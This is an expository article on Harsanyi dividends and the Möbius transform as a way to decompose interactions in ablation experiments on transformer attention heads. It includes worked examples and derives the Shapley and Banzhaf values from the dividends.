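# Harsanyi dividends and the Möbius transform as the basis of interaction decompositions

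## How an ablation experiment becomes a game with coalitions

Suppose every subset of a finite set has a number, such as the profit that each group of firms could earn by itself, or the score of a machine when only some of its parts work. There is exactly one way to give each subset a term so that every subset's number is the sum of its own term and the terms of all smaller subsets within it. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi, who used them in 1963 to generalize the Shapley value, an older rule for sharing a joint profit. The formula that computes them is the Möbius transform. Researchers who study neural networks get functions of this kind when they switch off parts of a network in various combinations and record how well the rest performs.

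### Players, coalitions and marginal contributions

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number to every subset of N. A subset S is a coalition, and v(S) is its coalition value. The empty set ∅ and the full set N count as coalitions, so a game with n players has 2ⁿ coalition values. For a player i outside S, the difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the marginal contribution of i to S. Each player has 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions, one for every coalition of the other players, and these can differ.

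These definitions also apply to players other than people or firms. In *NeuroGame Transformer* (2026), the players are tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model takes as input. In experiments on a network's internals, the players are usually components, especially attention heads, and a coalition is the set of components that the experimenter leaves intact while switching off the rest.

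Economists normally set v(∅) to zero, since a group without members earns nothing. In ablation experiments, v(∅) is generally not zero, because a network with all its listed components switched off still produces an output that can be scored.

### Attention heads and what it means to ablate one

Most of the experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each input token into a vector, called the residual stream, and a series of layers each add something to it. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head gives weight to certain positions in the text, copies information from them to the current position, and writes the result into the stream. The layer's output is the sum of what its heads write. Other layers, called MLPs, process each position separately. At the end, the network converts the stream into logits, one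 raw score for every token that might come next. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model often used in such experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. Since later heads compute from a stream that earlier heads have changed, the usefulness of one head can depend on another.

Ablating a component means replacing its output during a run with a substitute value, called the baseline. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the usual choices. Zero ablation inserts zeros, mean ablation inserts the component's average output over the task's inputs, and resample ablation inserts the component's output on another, randomly drawn input. The rest of the network keeps its weights and runs as before, but on a changed residual stream. An "intact" head therefore still does its own computation, but its output may differ a good deal from its output in the full model.

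Zero is the simplest baseline and probably the worst justified. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, so zeroing the head can disturb them even if the head carried no information about the input. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, give this as a possible reason for their noisy results with zeros, and they switched to means. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, classes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction, because it puts the network in a state that ordinary inputs do not produce. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally prefer to take the replacement from a second prompt that differs from the first in one chosen respect. This removes that piece of information and tends to leave the network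 closer to its normal operation.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can hurt a model. The replacement can delete information that the component carried, and it can "spoof" later layers by inserting information that is false or conflicts with what the intact parts supply. To limit spoofing, they proposed replacing the output with the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest loss. They tested this baseline on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small. For the median component, the damage was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. Whether the lowest-loss constant is the right way to represent an absent component is debatable. Because the damage varies so much between baselines, the coalition value v must be defined for a network and a baseline together, and changing the baseline changes both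 v and its dividends.

### The score

The experiment also needs one number per run. The standard task for GPT-2 small is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for the intact model over 100,000 prompts, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because plausible continuations other than the two names take up the rest.

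Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the logit difference with probability and with a measure of the change in the whole output distribution. They recommended the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that hurt performance. Heimersheim and Nanda add a reason that bears directly on interactions. Components add their outputs to the stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of the stream. Probability is not, so a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

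A score with that property creates interactions of its own. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, the logit difference is −4 with two heads ablated, and each intact head adds 2 regardless of the other. The heads do not interact in logits, but the probability of the right answer rises from 1.8% with neither head to 11.9% with one and 50% with both, so the second head appears to contribute almost four times as much as the first. Using the logit difference as the score avoids this, but only approximately, because the network rescales the residual stream before it computes the logits.

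It has a different weakness. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the difference also rises when the wrong answer's score falls. If an ablated network strongly favours the wrong answer, further indiscriminate damage that flattens its output will look like an improvement. This seems most likely in small coalitions, where most of the players are ablated.

### From a network to a table of values

With these pieces an experimenter can define a game in five choices:

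1. a trained network;
2. a list of n components, which become the players;
3. a baseline for each player;
4. a set of prompts;
5. a score, such as the logit difference.

For a coalition S, run the network on every prompt with each player outside S replaced by its baseline, and average the scores. The average is v(S). Repeating this for every subset of the list fills in the whole function:

v(S) = average over prompts x of score(network on x, players outside S at baseline)

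Wang and colleagues used a quantity of this form, F(C), the average logit difference when only the components in a set C remain. They were looking for a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for a behaviour, and found one with 26 heads that kept 87% of the full model's score. They did not compute F for every subset of those heads. If each head is a player, the circuit has about 67 million coalitions, and all 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³.

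With a shorter list the complete table is cheap. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, took ten heads from this circuit, computed mean baselines from 30 sentences with unrelated names, and measured the logit difference on 30 prompts for all 1,024 coalitions. They repeated this with five samples of prompts, and the whole job took about 21 minutes on one processor. (They record the negative of the logit difference, as a loss; the figures below have the sign turned so that higher is better.)

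Components that are not on the list of players stay intact in every run and form the context of the game. Here the context includes the other 134 heads of GPT-2 small and the MLPs, so v(∅) is the score of a network with only the ten listed heads ablated. A different list changes the values even for heads that appear on both. Aghilar and colleagues later expanded their list from ten heads to the 26 heads of the circuit. For one head, the sixth in layer 8 when counting from zero, the gain from leaving it intact while ablating every other player was 0.467 in the first game and 0.017 in the second. The second measurement also involved ablating the sixteen added heads, which had been part of the context in the first game.

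Context can also hide a component's effect. The circuit contains heads, called Name Movers by Wang and colleagues, that copy the right name to the output. When they ablated all the Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been largely idle took over the copying. An experimenter who lists the Name Movers and leaves these backup heads in the context would conclude that the Name Movers hardly matter.

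The function v also does not have to rise as coalitions grow, because the algebra allows any function on the subsets. Wang and colleagues found heads that push the output away from the correct name, so disrupting them raises the score. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroed groups of about five to ten heads in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. That is a gain of four problems out of 30, which may be partly luck.

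### Three heads

An invented game shows the difficulty that dividends address. The players are three heads, A, B and C, and the score is a logit difference. A and B do similar work and can partly replace each other, and both read what C has written into the residual stream. This loosely resembles the circuit in GPT-2 small, where the Name Movers depend on earlier heads that steer them away from the repeated name.

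| Heads left intact | Coalition value |
|---|---|
| none | v(∅) = 1 |
| A | v(A) = 2 |
| B | v(B) = 2 |
| C | v(C) = 1 |
| A, B | v(AB) = 2 |
| A, C | v(AC) = 5 |
| B, C | v(BC) = 4 |
| A, B, C | v(ABC) = 6 |

The measured importance of C depends on which other components are intact. With only C intact, the score is 1, the same as with all three ablated, so C adds nothing alone. Removing C from the full model lowers the score from 6 to 2. This loss is the knock-out damage D(C) = v(N) − v(N without C) = 4, and it is the largest of the three, since removing A lowers the score by 2 and removing B lowers it by 1. C therefore ranks last when each component is tested alone and first when each is removed from the full model. Both tests correctly measure C's marginal contribution, but to different coalitions. That contribution is 0 to the empty coalition, 3 to {A}, 2 to {B} and 4 to {A, B}.

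Published methods differ in this same way. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "denoising", which copies a component's output from a normal run into a run on a corrupted prompt to find what restores the behaviour, and "noising", which does the reverse to find what breaks it. Denoising one component resembles adding a player to the empty coalition, although the parts of the network that aren't players also run on the corrupted prompt. Noising one component resembles removing a player from N. In one of their two hypothetical circuits, the output requires both of two components, so denoising either one alone does nothing, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. In the other, either component is enough, and the results are reversed. The three-head game contains both patterns, because C is of no use without A or B, and A and B partly substitute for each other. With C intact, A adds 4 and B adds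 3, but the two together add 5.

No single number per head can reproduce the table, whichever test it comes from. If each head had a fixed worth, v(S) would be a constant plus the worths of the heads in S, and C would add the same amount to every coalition it joins. In the table, it adds four different amounts. Using the heads' solo gains (1, 1 and 0) as worths predicts 3 for the full model, where the table has 6. Using the knock-out damages (2, 1 and 4) predicts −1 for the empty coalition, where the table has 1. Even the least-squares fit to all eight values gives v(C) = 2.5 instead of 1.

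The same thing happens in trained networks. In the ten-head game of Aghilar and colleagues, a layer 4 head that passes on information about the previous token changed the logit difference by −0.02 when it was the only player left intact, and by +0.44 when added to its most favourable coalition. They conclude that one number per head is not enough.

Adding one joint ablation to the single ablations does not settle the matter either. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effects of zero-ablating five heads that give weight to an opponent's past moves in a game. No single head shifted the model's preference between two answers by more than 0.072, and all five together shifted it by 0.041. The heads may have opposing effects that cancel when added, or they may interact. Five heads have 32 coalitions, and the single and joint ablations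 cover only seven of them, counting the intact model. Measuring the other 25 could distinguish the two explanations.

The full table has the information, but only as totals. The value v(AC) = 5 combines the network's score with all three heads ablated, what A adds alone, what C adds alone, and what appears only when A and C are both intact. We want to know how much of the score belongs to each group but to none of its subgroups. For A and C, we can find this by subtracting by hand. Of the 5 points, 1 is present with no head intact, A adds 1, C adds 0, and the remaining 3 belong to the pair.

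## The Möbius transform and the dividends it produces

The subtraction that left 3 points for A and C together works for any coalition, as long as one starts with the smallest coalitions and works upwards. The dividend m(S) is the coalition value v(S) minus the dividends of all proper subsets of S, meaning every subset except S itself:

m(S) = v(S) − Σ_{T⊊S} m(T)

Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek (2022) define dividends recursively in *Values of Games for Information Decomposition*. The empty coalition has no proper subsets, so m(∅) = v(∅). A single player's dividend is what the player adds to the empty coalition. A pair's dividend is what the pair adds beyond what its two members add separately. The recursion for the three heads is as follows.

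| Coalition S | v(S) | Sum of dividends of proper subsets | m(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AB | 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | −1 |
| AC | 5 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 3 |
| BC | 4 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 2 |
| ABC | 6 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 + 3 + 2 = 7 | −1 |

The eight dividends add up to 6, the score of the intact model. The dividends of all subsets of any smaller coalition likewise add up to that coalition's value.

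C adds nothing by itself, so its own dividend is 0, and its importance in the full model comes from the pairs AC and BC. Ablating C in the full model removes the dividend of every coalition that includes C. These dividends sum to 0 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 points, which is C's knock-out damage. Adding C to {A} contributes only 0 + 3 = 3 points, and adding it to {B} only 0 + 2 = 2. The conflicting importance scores for C are thus sums of different subsets of the same four dividends.

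A coalition's dividend can be negative even when none of its heads harms the score. Either A or B alone raises the score by 1 point, to 2, and the score is still 2 when both are intact. Adding the two solo effects counts the same point twice, so the dividend of −1 subtracts the extra point.

### The closed formula and its proof

The recursion needs all the smaller dividends before it can produce a larger one. A closed formula, the Möbius transform, computes each dividend directly from the coalition values:

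m(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

Here |S| is the number of players in S. A subset T gets a plus sign if it lacks an even number of the players in S, and a minus sign if it lacks an odd number. The inverse formula recovers the values from the dividends:

v(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} m(T)

The inverse formula is the recursion with m(S) moved to the other side. The recursive dividends are therefore the only numbers that satisfy it, because each step of the recursion has only one unknown. The remaining step is to prove that the alternating sum produces these same dividends.

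Replace each v(T) in the alternating sum by the dividends that make it up:

Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} Σ_{L⊆T} m(L)

Then collect all the terms that contain the same m(L). This dividend occurs once for every T that lies between L and S, so the sum becomes

Σ_{L⊆S} m(L) · Σ_{L⊆T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|}

Let d be the number of players in S that are not in L. A set T between L and S contains all of L and lacks some number k of these d players. There are "d choose k" such sets, and each has the sign (−1)^k. By the binomial theorem, the inner sum is

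Σ_{k=0}^{d} (d choose k)(−1)^k = (1 − 1)^d

This is 0 whenever d is at least 1. If d = 0, then L = S and the inner sum has the single term 1. Every dividend except m(S) therefore cancels, which completes the proof. In the three-head game, for instance, m(A) is part of v(A), v(AB), v(AC) and v(ABC). In the formula for m(ABC) these values have the signs +, −, − and +, so m(A) drops out.

The formula is linear in the coalition values, so averaging ablation scores over prompts also averages the dividends. A pair of heads with a dividend of +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half has a dividend of 0 in the averaged game. Applying a nonlinear function to the score, however, changes the dividends in ways that rescaling cannot undo. In the earlier example of two heads that each add 2 to a logit difference of −4, the pair's dividend is 0 when the score is the logit difference, but 50.0 − 11.9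 − 11.9 + 1.8 = 28 percentage points when the score is the probability of the right answer.

### Unanimity games and the polynomial

For a coalition T, the unanimity game u_T assigns 1 to every coalition that contains all of T and 0 to every other coalition. In an ablation experiment, this would be a network that scores 1 when all the heads in T are intact and 0 otherwise, regardless of the other heads. Every coalition contains the empty set, so u_∅ is 1 everywhere.

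Multiply each unanimity game by the dividend of its coalition and add the results. For a given S, only the terms with T ⊆ S are non-zero, and the inverse formula shows that they sum to v(S). Hence

v = Σ_{T⊆N} m(T) u_T

Every game is therefore a weighted sum of unanimity games. The games on n players form a vector space of dimension 2ⁿ, because a game can assign any number to each of the 2ⁿ coalitions. The 2ⁿ unanimity games span this space, so they form a basis, and the dividends are the unique coordinates of v in that basis.

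The same sum can take the form of a polynomial. Let x_i be 1 if player i is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The product of the variables for the players in T is 1 exactly when all of T is intact, so it is the same function as u_T. The three-head game becomes

f(x) = 1 + x_A + x_B − x_A x_B + 3x_A x_C + 2x_B x_C − x_A x_B x_C

The polynomial has no squares or higher powers, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. It is multilinear, meaning linear in each variable when the others stay fixed. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens (2000), in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, credit Peter Hammer and Sergiu Rudeanu with showing that every real function of 0/1 variables can be written as exactly one such polynomial.

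If a model already has this form, one can read off the dividends without calculation. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₁x₃ − 15, where the players are three input features that change from 0 to 1. The dividends are −15 for the empty coalition, 2 for the first feature, −3 for the second, 1 for the pair of the first and third, and 0 for every other coalition.

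In 1972 the game theorist Guillermo Owen extended the polynomial to values of x_i between 0 and 1. If each player i is intact with probability x_i, independently of the others, then f(x) is the expected score. Setting all three variables to ½ in the example gives 2.875, the average of the eight coalition values. The value of f at x_A = ½ may differ considerably from the score the network would get if head A's output were halfway between its normal output and its baseline, because the polynomial is built only from runs in which each head was fully intact or fully ablated.

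### The dividend of the empty coalition

The basis element u_∅ is unnecessary in much of the game-theoretic literature, where v(∅) = 0. Kroupa and colleagues, whose games satisfy this condition, set m(∅) to 0. The documentation for tucoopy, a software library for cooperative games, describes the empty coalition's dividend as always zero. In an ablation game, m(∅) equals v(∅), which is seldom zero. Grabisch (2015), in *Bases and transforms of set functions*, includes u_∅ in the basis so that it also covers functions with nonzero v(∅).

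Setting m(∅) to zero by convention when v(∅) is not zero changes all the other dividends. If the recursion on the three-head game starts with m(∅) = 0, the single heads get 2, 2 and 1 instead of 1, 1 and 0. The pairs AB, AC and BC get −2, 2 and 1 instead of −1, 3 and 2, and the triple gets 0 instead of −1. Each dividend of odd order is too high by v(∅), and each dividend of even order is too low by the same amount, so every pair gets the same spurious interaction. The mistake is hard to notice because the wrong dividends still add up to the right value for every coalition except the empty one.

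Subtracting v(∅) from every coalition's value avoids this. It makes the empty coalition's value zero and leaves the dividends of all other coalitions unchanged. Those dividends add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference in value between the intact network and the network with all players ablated, which is 5 points in the example.

### Dividends as discrete derivatives

One can take differences of marginal contributions in turn. For players i and j and a coalition T that contains neither, the contribution of j with i intact, minus the contribution of j with i ablated, is

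v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

A positive result means that each player contributes more when the other is there. Repeating the step for every player in a group S produces the discrete derivative of S at the context T, which Grabisch and colleagues write as

Δ_S v(T) = Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|L|} v(L ∪ T)

When T is empty, the right-hand side is the Möbius transform. So m(S) is the discrete derivative of S at the empty context, where every player outside S is ablated. In any other context, the discrete derivative includes further dividends:

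Δ_S v(T) = Σ_{L⊆T} m(S ∪ L)

The dividend of −1 for all three heads together is the change in the interaction between A and B when C is restored. With C ablated, that interaction is m(AB) = −1. With C intact, it is m(AB) + m(ABC) = −2, which matches their joint gain of 5 minus their separate gains of 4 and 3. The three heads enter the formula symmetrically, so the dividend is also the change in the interaction between A and C when B is restored, from 3 to 2.

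If a head makes no difference to any coalition, every coalition that includes it has a dividend of 0. If a head adds the same amount to every coalition, its own dividend can be non-zero, but every larger coalition that includes it has a dividend of 0. A network whose listed heads have strictly additive effects therefore has no non-zero dividends above order 1.

A pair's dividend measures how two heads interact in the empty context, where all other heads are ablated. It depends on four coalition values: neither head intact, each head alone, and both. In a ten-head game, at least eight heads are ablated in all four runs, and the logit difference is probably least reliable in these runs. In the full context, where all other heads are intact, the pair's interaction can be larger, smaller or of the opposite sign. It equals the sum of the dividends of all coalitions that contain the pair, which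 is known as the co-Möbius transform.

Dividends also depend on the list of players. Suppose an experimenter adds a set M of heads to the list. These heads were always intact in the old game, so the old dividend of S is the discrete derivative of S in the new game at the context M. By the formula above, it equals the new dividend of S plus the new dividends of all coalitions that combine S with some of the added heads. For example, the solo gain of the layer 8 head, which is its dividend, fell from 0.467 to 0.017 when Aghilar and colleagues expanded their list. If the prompts and baselines were the same, the new dividends of the coalitions made up of this head and one or more of the sixteen added heads sum to the difference of 0.450.

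### Computing all the dividends quickly

Applying the closed formula to each coalition separately repeats a lot of work. A coalition with k players requires 2ᵏ terms. In a game with n players, the total over all coalitions is 3ⁿ, because each player can be outside S, in S but not in T, or in both. For ten players, that is 59,049 terms.

A faster method takes the players one at a time:

1. Make a list with one entry for every coalition, and fill in the coalition values.
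2. Choose a player i. For every coalition S that contains i, subtract the entry for S without i from the entry for S.
3. Repeat step 2 with each of the other players, always using the updated entries.

After the pass for the last player, the list contains the dividends. Each player belongs to half of the coalitions, so each pass takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ subtractions and all n passes take n·2ⁿ⁻¹, or 5,120 for ten players. The passes for the three-head game look like this.

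| Coalition | Start: v(S) | After A | After B | After C: m(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AB | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AC | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| BC | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ABC | 6 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

The entries in the bottom row are discrete derivatives of increasing order. The 2 is A's marginal contribution to {B, C}, the −2 is the interaction between A and B with C intact, and the −1 is the dividend of {A, B, C}. Running the same passes with addition instead of subtraction turns the dividends back into coalition values.

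The method works because the Möbius transform for n players is n single-player transforms applied in succession, and each pass performs one of them. Grabisch and colleagues describe the same structure with matrices. The matrix for n players consists of four blocks, each a multiple of the matrix for n − 1 players. For the Möbius transform, the multiples are 1 and 0 in the top row and −1 and 1 in the bottom row. The tucoopy library uses a fast transform of this type, which updates the list in place and so needs no second table.

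With 26 players, the size of the larger game above, the fast method takes about 872 million subtractions, which an ordinary computer can do easily, while direct summation has about 2.5 trillion terms. But the fast method does not reduce the number of ablations needed to measure the 67 million coalition values. At the speed of the ten-head experiment by Aghilar and colleagues, a single sample of all 26-head coalitions would take about six months.

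### The history of dividends and of the transform

Before the term "dividend" was introduced, Shapley (1953) wrote each game as a weighted sum of unanimity games in *A Value for n-Person Games* to derive the value now named after him. He used a few principles to find the fair division of each unanimity game, then added up the results.

The word "dividend" comes from Harsanyi's work on bargaining. Hart recounts in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets* that Harsanyi's papers of 1959 and 1963 proposed a solution for games without transferable utility. Players in such games cannot pass gains to one another in a common currency, so a coalition has a range of possible payoff combinations instead of a single total. In the usual account of the model in Harsanyi (1963), *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*, each coalition pays dividends to its members, and a player's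 final payoff is the sum of the dividends from all the coalitions they belong to. Harsanyi's dividend is thus the amount one coalition pays one player, but later game theorists also use the word for the whole amount m(S), before any division among the members. Ablation games need only this later usage, since every coalition of heads has a single score.

Mathematicians reached the formula independently. In 1832 August Möbius found how to recover a function on the whole numbers from its sums over divisors. Rota (1964), in *On the Foundations of Combinatorial Theory I. Theory of Möbius Functions*, treated this as one case of recovering a function from its cumulative sums over a partially ordered set. For the integers in their usual order, the solution is to subtract each running total from the next. Rota compared the general inversion to the fundamental theorem of calculus, with the Möbius function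 as the counterpart of the difference operator.

For subsets ordered by inclusion, the coefficients in the general inversion formula are +1 and −1, as in the closed formula. This case is the principle of inclusion and exclusion, which counts the members of overlapping sets by adding the sizes of the sets, subtracting the overlaps of two, adding back the overlaps of three, and so on. Rota credited Louis Weisner, Philip Hall and Morgan Ward with earlier versions of the general formula, but noted that they had not pursued its uses in combinatorics.

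The general theory is useful when some coalitions are impossible. Kroupa and colleagues study games with a hierarchy, in which a coalition that includes a player must also include all of that player's subordinates. The recursive definition still works when restricted to the permitted coalitions, but the alternating sum runs over only some of the permitted subsets.

Grabisch and colleagues later brought several of these lines of work together by presenting the Möbius transform, the co-Möbius transform and two families of interaction indices as alternative representations of one function, with formulas to convert between them. They also point out that the dividend m(S) is called a "mass" in evidence theory, which deals with degrees of belief. There, v(S) is the belief in a set of possibilities, and m(S) is the mass assigned to exactly that set.

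### What uniqueness leaves open

Each game has exactly one set of dividends, but it also has exactly one set of coordinates in any other basis. Grabisch presents a lemma from earlier work with Ulrich Faigle that pairs every basis with its own invertible transform, and tabulates eight such pairs. Uniqueness therefore does not show that dividends are the correct description of how a network's parts interact. Two networks with the same coalition values also have the same dividends, even if they compute those values by different internal processes.

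A small change of variables shows how much depends on the basis. Let y_i be 1 if player i is ablated and 0 if it is intact. The three-head game is then

6 − 2y_A − y_B − 4y_C − 2y_A y_B + 2y_A y_C + y_B y_C + y_A y_B y_C

This polynomial reproduces all eight coalition values, and its coefficients, like the dividends, are unique. C's own coefficient is now −4, the largest of the three heads, whereas its dividend is 0. The dividends describe the effects of adding heads to a network with all three ablated, while the new coefficients describe the effects of removing heads from the intact network.

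The dividends give the only decomposition in which the term for each coalition T depends only on the players in T and is zero whenever at least one of them is ablated. This is because only multiples of u_T satisfy both conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take a related approach for machine-learning models, and argue that under modest assumptions there is a unique full account of the interactions between features.

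Whether the requirement is modest for attention heads depends on the baseline. The requirement treats the ablated state as the natural zero, which is reasonable if the baseline represents a component that supplies no information, but less convincing if the baseline itself disturbs later layers, as zero ablation can. Someone who regards the intact network as the natural reference could instead require that a term vanish whenever one of its members is intact. Only the coefficients in y meet this condition.

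Dividends have another limitation when a researcher keeps only the low-order terms. Grabisch notes that the unanimity basis is not orthogonal, so a change in one coefficient can partly make up for a change in another. Keeping the dividends up to order 1 in the three-head game leaves the approximation 1 + x_A + x_B. It is exact for the empty coalition and the single heads, but it gives 3 for the full model instead of 6, and its squared errors over the eight coalitions add up to 23. The least-squares fit with one number per head is 0.25 + 1.75x_A + 1.25x_B + 2.25x_C, and its squared errors add up to 5.5. By contrast, dropping the higher-order terms of an orthogonal basis, such as the Fourier basis common in computer science, leaves the least-squares fit of the remaining order.

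## How Shapley and Banzhaf values divide the dividends among single players

The dividend of a single head belongs to that head alone, but the 3 points of the pair AC belong to A and C jointly, so giving each head one importance score requires a rule for dividing them. The two standard rules are the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value. Both give every member of a coalition the same share of its dividend, but the size of that share differs between the two rules for coalitions of three or more.

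### Equal shares from four axioms

A value, in the technical sense, is a rule that assigns a number φ_i(v) to each player i of a game v. Shapley looked for a rule that meets a few conditions, which *A Dividend-Based Approach to the Solidarity Value* (Bora, Borkotokey and Kakoty, 2026) states as four axioms. Efficiency requires the players' numbers to add up to the value of the full coalition. In an ablation game the total should be v(N) − v(∅), since no player produces the score that remains when all of them are ablated. Symmetry requires equal numbers for two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. The null-player axiom gives zero to a player who never changes a coalition's value by joining it. Additivity requires a player's number in the sum of two games to equal the sum of that player's numbers in the separate games.

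Consider a game that consists of one unanimity game multiplied by its dividend, m(T)u_T, where T is not empty. Players outside T never change its value, so they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal numbers. These must add up to m(T), so each member gets m(T)/|T|. In the constant game m(∅)u_∅ every player is null and gets nothing. Any game v is the sum of such games, so additivity gives

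φ_i(v) = Σ_{T∋i} m(T)/|T|

This is the Shapley value. The argument rules out every other formula, and we can easily check that this one meets all four axioms. Faigle and Grabisch (2015), in *Bases and Linear Transforms of Cooperation Systems*, mention the proof as one that the right basis shortens to a few lines. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016) trace the equal-split reading to Harsanyi's 1959 paper. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, credits Harsanyi's 1963 paper and uses the formula to value an AI agent's stored memories.

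For the three heads, the division looks like this.

| Dividend | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| m(A) = 1 | 1 | | |
| m(B) = 1 | | 1 | |
| m(C) = 0 | | | 0 |
| m(AB) = −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | |
| m(AC) = 3 | 3/2 | | 3/2 |
| m(BC) = 2 | | 1 | 1 |
| m(ABC) = −1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Shapley value | 5/3 | 7/6 | 13/6 |

The Shapley values add up to 5, which is v(N) − v(∅). C has the highest score because it gets half of each of the two large pair dividends.

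Some values do not satisfy the null-player rule. Suppose head 1 adds 1 point to every coalition it joins and head 2 never adds anything. The Shapley value gives them 1 and 0. The solidarity value, which Bora and colleagues study, gives them 0.75 and 0.25, because it credits each player with the average marginal contribution of everyone in the coalition. That may suit a cooperative that wants to support its weaker members, but it would be a defect for an experimenter who wants to know which heads affect the score.

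### Who arrives last

The Shapley value can also be described without dividends. If all players start ablated and are restored one at a time, a player's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all n! orderings.

This gives the same numbers because a player's marginal contribution is the sum of the dividends that become available when it joins. The dividend m(T) becomes available when the last member of T arrives, and that member gets all of it. Each member of T is the last among them to arrive in n!/|T| of the n! orderings, so on average each gets m(T)/|T|.

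Three heads can be ordered in six ways. C comes first in two of the orderings and adds 0 each time. It comes last in two others and adds 4 each time. It adds 3 in the ordering A, C, B and 2 in the ordering B, C, A. These contributions total 13, so their average is 13/6.

### The Banzhaf value and its surplus

The lawyer John Banzhaf proposed his index in 1965 for voting games, in which a coalition either wins or loses. Leipzig University's *Applied Cooperative Game Theory* credits Guillermo Owen with the extension to games in general. The Banzhaf value of player i is the plain average of its marginal contributions to all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions of the other players:

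B_i(v) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ_{S⊆N∖{i}} [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

A marginal contribution to S includes m(T) only if S contains all the other |T| − 1 members of T. If S is equally likely to be any coalition of the other players, each of these members is in it with probability ½, independently of the rest. Therefore

B_i(v) = Σ_{T∋i} m(T)/2^(|T|−1)

C's Banzhaf value is 2.25, the average of its four marginal contributions (0, 3, 2 and 4). A and B have Banzhaf values of 1.75 and 1.25. The three values sum to 5.25, which is 0.25 more than the heads' joint effect on the score.

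The surplus comes from the triple. The Banzhaf value gives each member of a t-player coalition 1/2^(t−1) of the coalition's dividend, so the shares add up to the whole dividend for one or two players, three quarters of it for three, half for four, and only about 2% for ten. The triple's dividend is −1, but its three heads together receive only −0.75, so the total is 0.25 too high. If the triple's dividend were +1, the total would be 0.25 too low.

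The Banzhaf value therefore violates efficiency but satisfies the other three axioms. *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (Dubey, Neyman and Weber, 1981) characterized the class of rules it belongs to, called semivalues, which satisfy all of Shapley's axioms except possibly efficiency.

The violation matters when dividing a profit, because nobody can hand out 5.25 when there is only 5. Someone approximating a network's behaviour may still prefer the Banzhaf value, because 1.75, 1.25 and 2.25 are also the slopes of the least-squares fit given earlier. Banzhaf values always equal these slopes when the fit counts all coalitions equally. Each player is then intact in half of the runs, independently of the others, so its slope is the average score with the player intact minus the average score with it ablated. For C, that is 4 − 1.75 = 2.25.

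### Two readings of the polynomial

Both values also come from differentiating the multilinear polynomial f. For C, the derivative is

∂f/∂x_C = 3x_A + 2x_B − x_A x_B

Setting every variable to the same number t gives 5t − t², which is C's expected marginal contribution when each of the other heads is intact with probability t. This equals C's solo gain of 0 at t = 0 and its knock-out damage of 4 at t = 1. The average over t from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value, 5/2 − 1/3 = 13/6, and the value at t = ½ is the Banzhaf value, 2.25.

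The general proof differentiates m(T) times the product of the variables in T with respect to x_i, which removes one factor and leaves m(T)t^(|T|−1) when every variable equals t. Its integral from 0 to 1 is m(T)/|T|, and its value at ½ is m(T)/2^(|T|−1). Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, credit the integral formula to Owen's work of 1972, and Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the Banzhaf value*, gave the midpoint formula. The derivative along the diagonal is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1, so n evaluations determine it. Heidari and Rabusseau use this to compute exact Shapley values for an approximation of the original game. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) addresses the related problem of dividing a change in a multilinear quantity among its inputs, with applications to pay-per-click advertising and portfolio analysis.

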